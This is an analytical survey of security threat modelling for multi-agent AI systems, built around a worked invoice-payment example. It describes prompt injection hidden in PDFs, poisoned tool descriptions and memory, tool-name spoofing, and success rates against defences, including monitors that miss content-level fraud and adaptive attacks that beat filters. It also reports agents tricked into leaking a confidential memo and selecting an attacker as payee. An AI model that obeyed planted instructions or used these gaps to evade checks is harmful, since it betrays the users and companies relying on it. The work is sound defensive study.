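In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep STRIDE's categories but split tampering in two. They examined the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer with access to files, passwords and the command line. Their diagram has three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary, they asked what an attacker could send across, what privileged operation would follow, and which code stood between the two.

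For tampering, the last question had two answers. Untrusted text can get into the prompt builder, which assembles what the model reads, or into the code that writes to memory. Untrusted data can also reach the tool dispatcher, which turns the model's output into file operations and system commands.

Text that enters the prompt and output that leaves the model need separate checks. For example, some programs insert the name of the current folder into the system prompt. Folder names can contain line breaks, so whoever names the folder can add a line to the agent's instructions. Removing the line breaks fixes this, but it doesn't block a dangerous file path that the model produces later.

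Zhang and colleagues left out two of STRIDE's threats, denial of service and repudiation. They excluded denial of service because it usually appears as resource exhaustion at runtime, which a source code audit can't observe. They filed cases with a visible cause in the code, such as a missing size limit, under other headings. They excluded repudiation because it concerns the integrity of audit logs, which they considered separate from the coding flaws they were looking for. Both exclusions make sense for a code scanner, but a company that used the resulting five categories as its whole threat model would have no reminder to check its logs.

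They then wrote search rules for these categories and tested them on 217 OpenClaw security advisories published after the rules were final. The share of advisories detected rose from 21.7% to 66.8% with one scanner, Semgrep, and from 13.8% to 75.1% with another, CodeQL. The standard was generous, since any warning in a file changed by the eventual fix counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's current code, only six of 50 sampled warnings were real.

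The improvement can't all be attributed to STRIDE, because Zhang and colleagues also studied 229 earlier advisories while writing the rules. Only three of the 47 Semgrep rules concern prompts, so the results provide little evidence about prompt injection.

### Eleven weaknesses and no repudiation

Lotfi and colleagues attached STRIDE labels to the eleven weaknesses they found in the A2A protocol. Four have two labels, for a total of 15 labels.

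| Threat | Labels | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure | 4 | Contexts without an owner, open streams, webhook addresses, lost identity |
| Spoofing | 3 | Unverified skills, signing keys, lost identity |
| Tampering | 3 | Contexts without an owner, artifacts sent in pieces, simultaneous access |
| Denial of service | 3 | Webhook addresses, circular delegation, no time limit on pauses |
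| Elevation of privilege | 2 | Simultaneous access, growing authority |
| Repudiation | 0 | None |

The lack of repudiation findings probably results from the study's method. Every finding had to violate a security goal in the A2A specification, which may have no goal about accountability. The automated search looked for problems such as missing permission checks and steps that a client could skip. Lotfi and colleagues also classified each finding's impact as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which left no category for a loss of accountability.

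At least one of the eleven, the loss of identity between agents, should have the missing label, repudiation. If a payment made through a bank's agent turns out to be fraudulent, the bank's log lists only the payments firm. The bank can't tell from it whether the finance manager requested the payment, the orchestrator made a mistake or the payments agent invented the request. This fits Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of repudiability as performing an illegal operation "without the ability to be traced". The signed record of delegations that Lotfi and colleagues propose would largely fix this too.

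*STRIDE-AI* broadens repudiation to mean losing track of where an output came from. Under that definition, the shared store has a repudiation problem whenever it holds a note about a supplier's new bank account without recording that the information came from the supplier.

The other numbers in the table also need caution because they count labels, which people apply loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, give privilege escalation as an example under spoofing.

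### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang and Habler (2025) say in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* that traditional frameworks are often inadequate for AI agents, which make their own decisions, use outside tools and can change over time. MAESTRO builds on STRIDE and similar methods but first divides the system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst then looks for threats within each layer and between layers.

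MAESTRO was applied to A2A in the month Google introduced the protocol. Many of the threats listed in that analysis have an obvious place in STRIDE. Impersonating an agent is spoofing, flooding a server with requests is denial of service, and copying a model by questioning it repeatedly is information disclosure. MAESTRO doesn't settle where prompt injection belongs either, because malicious content in messages appears as a threat to the model in the first layer, to the data in the second and to the protocol in the third.

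So AI-specific threats do fit STRIDE's categories. The claim that STRIDE misses them is more convincing if it means that people using STRIDE may forget to check for them. Someone going through MAESTRO's layers has to think about the model and the monitoring system. The monitoring layer led Huang and Habler to the threat of an attacker altering the logs to hide what they did. Both the A2A study and the OpenClaw audit leave out this kind of problem.

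A more serious gap in STRIDE is harm that involves no attacker. Microsoft lists overreliance on AI and harm from persuasive but incorrect outputs among the risks a threat model should cover. If the orchestrator misreads an amount and pays a supplier ten times too much, nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything in the usual sense. The original STRIDE paper allowed for accidents and counted data corruption by faulty code as tampering, but an engineer looking for attacks could easily miss a mistake.

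Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) recommends using both methods. It argues that STRIDE still works for AI systems, but that we can no longer assume each part of a system has a fixed role, because an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. In STRIDE per element, the company would normally draw the payments agent as an external entity, since another firm runs it, and would then consider only spoofing and repudiation. But the agent also handles the company's money and data, so the other four threats need attention as well.

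### Likelihoods and sequences

A STRIDE analysis produces an unranked list of threats. To rank them, some teams add DREAD, which scores each threat on factors such as how much damage it could do and how easy it is to exploit. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (2024) applies both methods to software built on language models. It rates denial of service high for damage, reproducibility and exploitability. Repudiation is rated medium for damage and low to medium for exploitability.

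Microsoft also tried DREAD, but Shostack thought it added numbers without defining their scales, which risked making a judgment look like a calculation. The same objection applies to MAESTRO's analysis of A2A, which gives message injection a "high likelihood" without any data on how often it happens.

STRIDE is also weak at finding attacks that exist only as a sequence of steps, such as a fraudulent payment in which every agent stays within its permissions. Hernan and colleagues admit they can't show that safe parts make a safe system, and say that threats often appear only when smaller systems are combined.

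Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says that STRIDE "is not a substitute for thinking like an attacker". When Microsoft told its engineers to think like an attacker, Shostack found that the advice meant nothing to many of them. He suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see why such advice is hard to follow.

An attack tree gives the team a more definite task. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* builds such trees from the threats found in an earlier STRIDE analysis, with the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways of reaching it underneath. For the invoice system, the goal could be a payment to the wrong account. The team would then work backwards, asking which agents can cause a payment, what each one reads first, and who could have written any of that material.

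## What does a STRIDE analysis of the three planes look like?

A STRIDE analysis begins with a data-flow diagram, but the invoice system is small enough to describe in words. The company does not control the supplier, the payments firm or the bank that makes the payment. It runs the reader agent and the orchestrator. The reader agent uses two MCP servers written by other people, one for email and one for PDFs. The mailbox, the agents' conversation histories, the logs and the shared store all store data.

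Six flows connect these parts:

1. The supplier emails a PDF to the company's mailbox.
2. The email and PDF servers send the reader agent their tool descriptions.
3. The reader agent calls the tools, and the servers return results.
4. The reader agent sends the orchestrator a summary.
5. The orchestrator reads from the shared store and writes to it.
6. The orchestrator sends the payments agent a request and receives status reports and a confirmation.

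The system has trust boundaries at the mailbox, between the reader agent and its tool servers, and between the company and the payments firm. Two more are easy to miss because the company owns both sides. The summary crosses one between the reader agent and the orchestrator, because the orchestrator can edit supplier records and the reader agent can't. The shared store needs the other because text can stay there long after the task that produced it has ended.

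Real designs divide the work even further. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) has separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them, proposing payments and making them. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents at run time, describes such an attack, in which a hidden instruction in an invoice makes an assistant replace the vendor's bank account with the attacker's. Its suggested controls include giving the assistant read-only access and having a person confirm bank accounts.

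### Eighteen threats and eighteen checks

According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), threats without countermeasures make "a list nobody can act on", so each cell below pairs a threat with a check.

| Threat type | A2A data plane | State management plane | Tool interface plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker copies the payments agent's card and changes the address. Check: verify the card's signature with a key obtained separately from the firm. | A planted note poses as a finance manager's decision. Check: have the harness record who wrote each entry. | A stranger's server offers a tool with the same name as the PDF extractor. Check: identify each tool by its server as well as its name. |
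| Tampering | The reader agent's summary includes a false bank account. Check: accept only fixed fields, with none for bank accounts. | Compaction turns a false claim into a note that states it as fact. Check: refuse to save bank accounts as notes. | A provider adds an instruction to a tool description after approval. Check: compare the description with a saved fingerprint. |
| Repudiation | The payments firm denies that the company asked for a payment to this account. Check: keep signed copies of requests and confirmations. | The log attributes every edit to the orchestrator, whoever prompted it. Check: link each edit to the text behind it. | A server's owner denies having returned a certain result. Check: log each result with its server and time. |
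| Information disclosure | Another customer uses the company's contextId to read its payment history. Check: have the payments agent verify who owns the context. | A search for one supplier returns another's bank details. Check: filter results by supplier in code. | Planted text makes the reader agent send private email to the PDF server. Check: let the tool accept only the current invoice's location. |
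| Denial of service | Payment tasks pause for information that never arrives. Check: limit how many tasks can pause and for how long. | One sender's documents fill the store with useless notes. Check: set a quota for each supplier. | An enormous PDF ties up the extractor. Check: limit file size and running time. |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider's text leads the orchestrator to request a payment. Check: compare the account with a list that no agent can edit. | A forged checkpoint runs code on the orchestrator's server. Check: load only approved types of object. | A link in an invoice makes a tool server contact an internal machine. Check: test the IP address at the moment of connection. |

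Real threats fall into some STRIDE categories more often than others, though the table gives each category equal space. When *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applied STRIDE to MCP, most of the threats it found were tampering or information disclosure.

Much the same check works against denial of service on every plane, namely a limit on size, number or time. Checks for tampering differ most between planes, because detecting a change requires something to compare the text with. A tool description has an approved version, so a saved fingerprint of that version can reveal any later change, but not whether the approved version was itself deceptive.

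The reader agent writes its summary from scratch, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. The orchestrator could compare the summary with the PDF, but then its own model would read the white line. If the summary has fixed fields, ordinary code can instead check the amount and invoice number against the purchase order.

A stored summary is even harder to check. It is supposed to differ from its source, so a fingerprint of the source will never match it, and after compaction the source may no longer be in the agent's context. The table's ban on account numbers stops only one kind of harmful note. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes planted memories that change which tools an agent chooses and in what order. An attacker can plant them through a few ordinary exchanges with the agent, without a malicious tool.

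In the invoice system, such a note could claim that this supplier's invoices are already verified and need no account check. Keeping the company's policies in a protected part of memory might not help, because the planning model also reads the unprotected part. The account check should therefore be in code that runs before every payment, whatever the orchestrator has planned.

For spoofing, the planes differ in how a component can prove its identity. An Agent Card can have a signature, but anyone can copy the name of an MCP tool. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) connected a client to a genuine payment provider's server and to an attacker's server that offered a tool with the same name. In 100 runs of each set-up, a client that took the first match always called the attacker's tool if the attacker's server came first in the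 list, and never if it came second. A client that compared descriptions broke ties at random, and it chose the attacker's tool 52 times when the attacker had copied the genuine description.

These numbers show that a tool's name is no evidence of who provides it. They follow from selection rules that the researchers programmed, so they don't measure how often real clients choose wrongly. The host can identify a tool's provider because it tracks which server each client is connected to, but in the shared store the only evidence of an entry's author is what the harness recorded.

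Fixed fields don't prevent every leak. A test case in *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling where an agent's information may go, hides a confidential token in an invoice's reference number. The agent has to email the invoice's status to a finance lead and a routine update to the whole company. In the invoice system, a payment request needs a reference number, so a check that covers only the number's format could let the token through to the payments firm. The check also has to cover who may receive that value.

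### From the PDF to the payment

Suppose someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added the white line to a genuine invoice. The line contains a new account number and an instruction to update the supplier's record. If every model along the way accepts it, the account number makes five crossings before the money moves.

| Crossing | STRIDE category | Evidence available to a check | Information already lost |
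|---|---|---|---|
| PDF server to reader agent | Tampering with the reader agent's prompt | The full text, the original file and the sender's address | The colour of the text |
| Reader agent to orchestrator | Spoofing, because an outsider's claim arrives as a colleague's finding | The reader agent's signature and the claim about a new account | The original wording and any sign that the claim was hidden |
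| Orchestrator to shared store | Elevation of privilege, because an outsider's text changes a protected record | The old and new account numbers, and the agent making the change | The link to the invoice, unless the harness saved it |
| Shared store to orchestrator | Tampering, because the orchestrator now relies on a false record | The current account number and the date it last changed | The old account number, unless the store keeps earlier versions |
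| Orchestrator to payments agent | Elevation of privilege, because the attacker's choice of account now has the company's authority | The company's credentials, the amount and the account number | The invoice, the summary and the history of the record |

No single crossing provides all the useful evidence. At the PDF server, a program could compare the extracted text with what a person would see on the page. This would expose the white line but miss the same claim in small black type. When the orchestrator edits the supplier's record, both the old and new account numbers are available, so this is a good time to phone the supplier. The payments agent doesn't have the original page, and it has the old number only if it has paid this supplier before.

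*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a similar loss of information between two agents on Clawith, an office platform. One agent, Morty, was an assistant serving a group chat. The other, Meeseeks, was a private agent that held a confidential acquisition memo. An automated testing service posed as an ordinary group member with no access to Meeseeks and asked Morty for the memo's figures.

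Morty refused at first. The supposed member then made up a quotation in which a project lead approved the request, and Morty accepted it without checking. Morty didn't tell Meeseeks who wanted the figures or that that person's permission was in dispute. Meeseeks read the warning that the memo was for management only and still sent Morty all three confidential details, which Morty posted in the group. In the main evaluation, the four testing services caused this leak in only one of 12 runs.

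Zhou and colleagues also tested something close to the last crossing. They planted a note in an invoice handled by a banking assistant made of several agents with separate roles. In one run, the assistant selected the attacker instead of the vendor as the payee, then asked the user to confirm the payment. The test ended there because it didn't send a reply to the assistant.

None of the 12 runs in the main evaluation led to a payment to the attacker, so the assistant never made one without confirmation. The runs can't show whether a user would have confirmed the payment. Both applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, so current models might behave differently.

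A user of the banking assistant had a reasonable chance of noticing the fraud because the payee's name didn't match the vendor's. In the invoice system, the orchestrator has already changed the supplier's record, so a confirmation screen would show the right supplier, the right amount and an account number that matches the record. To help the user notice the fraud, the screen would also have to show that the account number changed after the invoice arrived.

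### Valid steps and a fraudulent payment

Each step in the traced attack can pass its own permission check, and the payments agent receives genuine credentials and a correct amount. Someone can detect the fraud only by following the account number back to the text of an invoice, and invoice text alone should never be enough to change where the company sends money.

More signatures wouldn't necessarily help. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user approves and signs what to buy, then the finished cart, then the payment. These signatures protect the execution of the payment, but they don't prevent an attacker from manipulating the agent's reasoning beforehand.

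Several valid payments can also be wrong in combination. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The company also approves one alternative recipient for each payment, on the condition that at most one payment goes to its alternative. It later decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payment system can't verify this decision before the payments are due.

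An attacker who controls the payment agent can send the 12 units to the old recipient and the three smaller payments to their alternative recipients. All 24 units then go to the wrong recipients, although the company had approved each payment in advance. A 12-unit cap on changed payments doesn't stop this, because the three smaller payments total 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 units. Allowing only one changed payment reduces the worst loss to 12 + 4 = 16 units.

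No other rule can do better with the same information. A plan that changes only one of the 4-unit payments is also approved, so the system has to accept it, and in this case it sends 16 units to the wrong recipients. To prevent this, the system needs trustworthy evidence of which plan is current before the money moves. The invoice company faces a similar problem when a supplier really does change banks and approvals for the old and new accounts are both valid for a while.

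STRIDE's categories don't cover this well. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different threat-modelling method, argues that the categories leave out who the actor is and whether anyone authorised the action.

In addition to completing the 18-cell table, the analyst therefore needs to check every action that moves money or changes a record to see where each value in it first came from and whether that source was authorized to set it.

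One way to answer it is to draw the steps that an attack depends on. *MASAR* (2026), a method for telecom networks, starts with a STRIDE analysis and then arranges the threats in a graph of prerequisites. For the invoice system, at least four paths lead to a payment into the wrong account:

- The summary changes the supplier's record, and the orchestrator pays the account in the record.
- The orchestrator copies the account straight from the summary into a payment request.
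- The summary becomes a note, and the orchestrator uses the note a month later.
- A poisoned tool description makes the orchestrator change the record, with no invoice involved.

A defender can then look for a cut set, a group of controls that together block every path. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies this approach to dormant instructions that a later message activates across many agents. In that analysis, scanning models or filtering prompts can't block every path, because an instruction can enter through a model's training, its memory or another agent.

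In the invoice system, a check on edits to supplier records blocks only the first and last of the four paths on the list. Restricting the summary to fixed fields blocks the three paths that start with an invoice, but not the one that uses the poisoned tool description. Comparing the account in each payment request with a protected list blocks all four, so this check alone is a complete cut set for these paths, provided that it covers every request and no agent can edit the list.

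The protected list wouldn't stop a dishonest payments firm from accepting a correct request and sending the money elsewhere. The company could detect this after the money had gone by comparing its records with the supplier's statements, a task that *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* gives to a separate agent.

Matsuoka also warns against treating evidence for each link as evidence for the whole chain. Researchers have demonstrated every link in his scenario, but by early August 2026 Matsuoka had found no public report of an attack that used the full sequence. Likewise, the traced invoice attack is a plausible combination of demonstrated steps, and their success rates can't simply be multiplied because they come from different models and systems.

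### Which threats matter most?

A common way to rank threats is to multiply likelihood by impact. Anbiaee and colleagues do this for agent protocols:

R = L × I

The analysis scores likelihood L and impact I from 1 to 3 each. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. The impact score takes recovery into account, so a reversible change to data has medium impact at most. The likelihoods come from reading the protocols' designs, since there was little public experience with the protocols.

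Multiplication can hide the difference between a disaster and a nuisance. A rare fraud that loses money for good scores 1 × 3 = 3, and so does a frequent fault that someone can fix in a minute. With no data on how often either happens, the invoice company would do better to rank threats by the authority they reach, then by whether it can undo the damage:

1. **Control of a server.** A forged checkpoint or a request to an internal address may expose credentials and give access to other systems. The company can replace stolen credentials, but it can't recall copied data.
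2. **A lasting change of account.** A false supplier record or note can redirect every later payment to that supplier. The company can correct the entry but may not recover money that the attacker has withdrawn.
3. **A single wrong payment.** The loss is just as hard to reverse, but it stops at one invoice.
4. **Disclosure of payment data.** Nobody can make an attacker forget it, but reading the data doesn't allow the attacker to move money.
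5. **Delay.** Stalled tasks and oversized files can make payments late. The company can usually restart the work and pay any late fees.

A threat takes the rank of the worst result it can lead to. A poisoned tool description therefore ranks second if the orchestrator reads it, but lower if only the reader agent reads it and fixed fields limit what that agent can pass on. Repudiation has no rank of its own because it affects how much of the other damage the company can undo. Without a record of which payments relied on a false note, the company can't find them all.

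The order depends on a judgement that wide access is worse than a limited financial loss. A company paying medical bills might rank disclosure above a single wrong payment, because the invoices could reveal patients' illnesses. The order also depends on the design. A single wrong payment is less serious if the company holds each payment to a new account for two days, because it can cancel a fraudulent one during that time.

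### Checking the table against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* contains a much longer catalogue. Generative AI searched 86 chapters of technical material on agent systems, prepared for the paper, and found about 1,700 candidate threats specific to systems with several agents. A certified specialist in agent systems then reviewed them. The final catalogue has 193 main items in nine categories, including memory poisoning, data leakage, and identity and provenance. The items are plausible attacks found by reasoning about designs, and not all of them correspond to flaws in real products. Even so, the catalogue reveals four gaps in the 18-cell table.

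The largest gap is in the human approval of payments. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes an approval button labelled "Update customer record" that hides direct changes to a production database. Reviewers who receive too many requests may approve them without checking. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers, so an attacker could submit one on a Friday evening with a two-hour time limit. The invoice company should show the approver both account numbers and reject any request that expires.

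Another gap is that the logs may not be connected. Every plane in the table has a check against repudiation, but one agent may log the approval, another the tool call and a third the outcome. An investigator could then be unable to reconstruct the payment, even if each log is accurate. Recording the same invoice identifier at every step from the mailbox to the bank would connect the logs.

The table's denial-of-service row covers delays but not cost. An attacker could run up costs by sending invoices that make agents review each other's work repeatedly, which the catalogue calls a denial-of-wallet attack. If the first of three agents makes three rounds of revisions, and each round triggers three by the next agent, the third agent makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rounds. A spending limit for each invoice would cap the cost.

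The last gap doesn't fit any STRIDE category. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an orchestrator that ignores the white line in one test may obey it in the next. The company therefore needs to run each test many times.

The same team scored 16 security and governance frameworks against the catalogue. For each item, a framework received 1 point for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. The team counted an item as covered if it scored at least 2.

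The Agentic Security Initiative from OWASP, a group that publishes software security guidance, scored highest, at 65.3%. ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework for business agents, and a toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office both scored 62.2%. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, scored 52.8%. A set of Defense Department guidelines on responsible AI scored lowest, at 6.2%.

Even OWASP's guidance had direct remedies for only 28 of the 193 items (14.5%), and it covered another half of the catalogue moderately or indirectly. Across all 16 frameworks, unpredictable model behaviour had the lowest average score, 1.23, followed by data leakage at 1.34. Memory poisoning had the highest, but it was only 1.58 on a scale that starts at 1.

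The abstract's claim that no framework covers a majority of any category is too strong, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all the items must cover more than half of at least one category. The scores support the narrower conclusion that average coverage across the frameworks is low in every category.

Five items scored 1 in every framework, but only one is relevant to the invoice system. That item concerns attacks on efficiency and resource limits, and it overlaps with the missing check on costs. Of the other four, three concern specialised planning methods that the system doesn't use, and one is a heading for miscellaneous threats.

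The percentages also depend on how finely the catalogue divides each subject. It has 34 items on unpredictable behaviour and only seven on injection, so even excellent advice on prompt injection adds little to a framework's total. A company choosing a framework for the invoice system would learn more from the scores for individual categories. OWASP's guidance has the highest average for memory poisoning, identity and the link between agents and tools, and it ties for first on injection.

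## Which planes are most exposed, and how much do defences help?

Threat catalogues list possible attacks but not how often they would succeed. To rank the planes, researchers would have to attack all three in the same system and compare how often the attacks succeed. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest study, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* by Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy, covers tools and messages but not stored state.

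### Fourteen attacks on one system

Paul and Nandy built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among agents that retrieve company filings, run calculations, analyse data, check results against regulations and write the output. The attacker controls only some of the text the agents process. An attack succeeds if it makes an agent act outside its permitted scope, for example by leaking data or skipping a compliance check.

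The tests covered 14 types of attack, with 50 payloads for each. At this stage the agents' only protection was a system prompt telling them to refuse unauthorised requests.

| Route | Attack types and success rates | Average | Closest plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Poisoned document 48%, hostile API reply 44%, poisoned tool description 42%, altered output format 38% | 43% | Tool interface plane |
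| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's reply 36%, imitation of system messages 34%, overlong messages that push out the system prompt 28%, requests outside the normal chain of delegation 26% | 31% | A2A data plane |
| Orchestrator | Tasks sent to the wrong agent 32%, corrupted combined results 28%, workflows that never end 24% | 28% | Mostly A2A data plane |
| User input | Overridden instructions 22%, imitation of system text 18%, changed task 16% | 19% | None |

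With 200 attempts on each route, the 12-point gap between tool output and messages is probably not due to chance, but the 3-point gap between messages and the orchestrator could easily be.

The rates are less reliable than their order. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have long since replaced. For each attack, Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among the three, so the table shows worst cases and as a whole may not match any single model's results. They also revised payloads that failed in early rounds, so a high rate may partly reflect how much work went into that attack.

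It is also unclear from the paper where a message attack starts. The attacker can't write to an agent directly, so planted text has to get into one agent before that agent can pass it on. If the 31% counts both steps, it is the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If it counts only the second step, and the first succeeds as often as a typical tool attack (43%), the chance of both is 0.43 × 0.31, or about 13%.

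*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) suggests a different ranking. Every model it tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it. This is good evidence that models comply too readily with requests from other agents. However, it can't be compared with the 31%, because it counts the models that complied rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, and because the request came directly from the other agent.

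None of the 14 attacks targets persistent memory, so the study can't rank the state management plane. *MemHarmBench* (2026) found that injected instructions redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions in four combinations of agent and model. Those figures can't be fairly compared with the 43% because they cover only instructions that the agent had already retained, and leave out attacks that never got into memory.

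### Four defences, alone and together

Paul and Nandy then added four defences:

- **Message signing.** Each agent signs its messages and attaches a record of the agent and task they came from and of everyone who contributed earlier. Recipients quarantine unsigned messages.
- **Boundary sanitisation.** A filter at the edge of every agent checks the format and length of incoming and outgoing text, and a small classifier looks for instructions.
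- **Tool limits.** The infrastructure gives each agent only the tools its role needs.
- **Anomaly detection.** A monitoring agent compares messages with a map of who should be writing to whom.

| Defence | Tool output | Messages | Orchestrator | User input | All 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 43% | 31% | 28% | 19% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 19% | 21.0% |
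| Boundary sanitisation | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| Tool limits | 34% | 31% | 16% | 19% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 14% | 21.7% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The last column weights each route by its number of attack types. For all four defences together, this gives

(4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4 + 3 × 3.8) / 14 = 3.2%.

Paul and Nandy report 4.2% instead. The same weighting reproduces their starting figure of 31.2%, so the weighting doesn't explain the difference. They describe the remaining successes as attacks through tool output and user input, so they may have taken the plain average of those two rates and left out the other two routes. The error makes the defences look slightly worse than the table does, but the paper's headline result still doesn't follow from its own data.

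The defences' combined effect also differs from what their individual effects would predict. If each one let through the same share of attacks regardless of the others, tool attacks would succeed 6.6% of the time (43% × 9.5/43 × 34/43 × 38/43). The measured rate is 4.6%, so the defences seem to complement each other here. For orchestrator attacks, the same calculation gives 1.3%, but the measured rate is 3.4%, apparently because some of those attacks get past all the defences.

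The four defences add 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a workflow with 15 messages. Paul and Nandy don't report how many legitimate tasks the system still completes, which matters more than the delay. Their classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless text. If it checks 15 harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.977¹⁵, or about 29%, so a company that stopped the workflow at every alarm would block many legitimate payments to suppliers.

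### Filters, tool limits and monitors

Sanitisation is the most effective single defence, mainly because it works so well on tool output. However, the success rate for message attacks stays at exactly 31%, which is puzzling because the filters sit at every agent's boundary and include a length limit meant to stop overlong messages. Agents may reword planted text so that the classifier no longer recognises it, but rewording wouldn't get overlong messages past the length limit.

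In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put a language model between an agent and its tools. The model receives the user's task and the tool's output, and rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.0% to 74.1%.

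When Bhagwatkar and colleagues used an attacker that adapted to the defence, the attack success rate rose from zero to 30% on the benchmark's Slack tasks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also used adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. Paul and Nandy didn't revise their fixed set of payloads to get around their four defences, so their 3.2% is the rate for an attacker who doesn't respond to being blocked.

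Benchmarks can also make agents seem to perform worse under attack than they do. In Agent Security Bench, the test software added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent had chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose, the attack success rate with no defence fell from about 74% to 9%. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote the bill that the agent had to pay, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not complete the task.

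Tool limits reduce the overall rate least, from 31.2% to 26.1%. Their main benefit is that they blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Rewording the planted text can't give the reader agent a payment tool. But like any capability gating, tool limits can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs, such as the orchestrator's tool for editing supplier records.

Anomaly detection works best against attacks on the orchestrator, reducing their success rate by 84%. Paul and Nandy based it on *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which represents agents and tools as points on a graph and messages and tool calls as arrows. Its monitor looks for odd behaviour at a single point, along one arrow or over a whole path. He, Wu and colleagues demonstrated it in two case studies, an email assistant and Magentic-One.

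A monitor like this detects a task going to the wrong agent, but it would miss the fraudulent invoice, which passes through the expected reader, orchestrator and payments agents. To catch the invoice, the monitor would have to check the content of messages and flag a bank account number where there usually isn't one. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends using fast rules as a first filter and a language model to catch what they miss, which adds some delay.

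Paul and Nandy's version also has a practical problem. The monitoring agent can only read messages, and it runs alongside the workflow rather than in its path. They don't explain how it stops a step that is already under way. If an alert arrives after the money has been sent, it is useful mostly for investigating what happened.

### What can a signature prove?

Message signing has the most striking result in the table, a 91% cut in successful message attacks, but this result is also the hardest to believe. The attacker in this study controls no agents, so honest agents sign the planted text when they pass it on. The attack therefore doesn't need to forge a signature, which Paul and Nandy argue injected instructions can't do.

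The numbers are also not quite consistent. Signing is supposed to prevent three of the four message attacks, all except overlong messages. If it stopped those three completely and overlong messages still succeeded 28% of the time, the average success rate would be 28/4 = 7%. For the average to be 2.8%, overlong messages could succeed at most 11.2% of the time, but signing doesn't limit message length. Also, 2.8% of 200 payloads is 5.6 payloads, so the figure must come from repeated runs or some averaging that the paper doesn't describe.

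Something other than the signature must account for most of the gain. The record of earlier contributors could explain it if agents refuse instructions that trace back to an outside document, but Paul and Nandy describe no such rule. Alternatively, the test may have inserted hostile messages directly into the channel without a valid key. The signature check would reject those automatically, but the test would then cover a different attacker. The paper gives too little detail to choose between these explanations.

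*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separately tested tampering before and after signing. In the system tested, an orchestrator reads a user's request and lists its mandatory requirements, and ordinary code signs the list. Two worker agents propose settings, another agent merges them into a decision, and a program checks the decision against the list. An outcome counts as unsafe if the system goes ahead with a decision that breaks one of the user's requirements.

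Signing prevented every unsafe decision when an attacker altered the list in transit between agents. Without signatures, the rate of unsafe decisions was 79.2% for Qwen3-8B, 50.0% for gpt-oss-20b and 91.7% for gemma-4-12b. The results were completely different when the attacker instead added one line to the text that the orchestrator read before signing.

| Model | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, planted line | Unsigned list, planted line |
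|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 80.6% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 100% |

Every unsafe decision in the middle column came from a list that was already corrupt when the code signed it. Chen and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-20b's slightly better results with signing to variation in the later agents' responses, because the signed and unsigned versions used identical corrupted lists. Larger models might ignore the planted line more often than these small ones.

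Signing also makes the system refuse tasks that have been tampered with. With Qwen3-8B, it abandoned 97.9% of the tasks whose lists an attacker had altered. Abandoning a task is better than making a wrong payment, but an attacker on the channel can still stop the payments.

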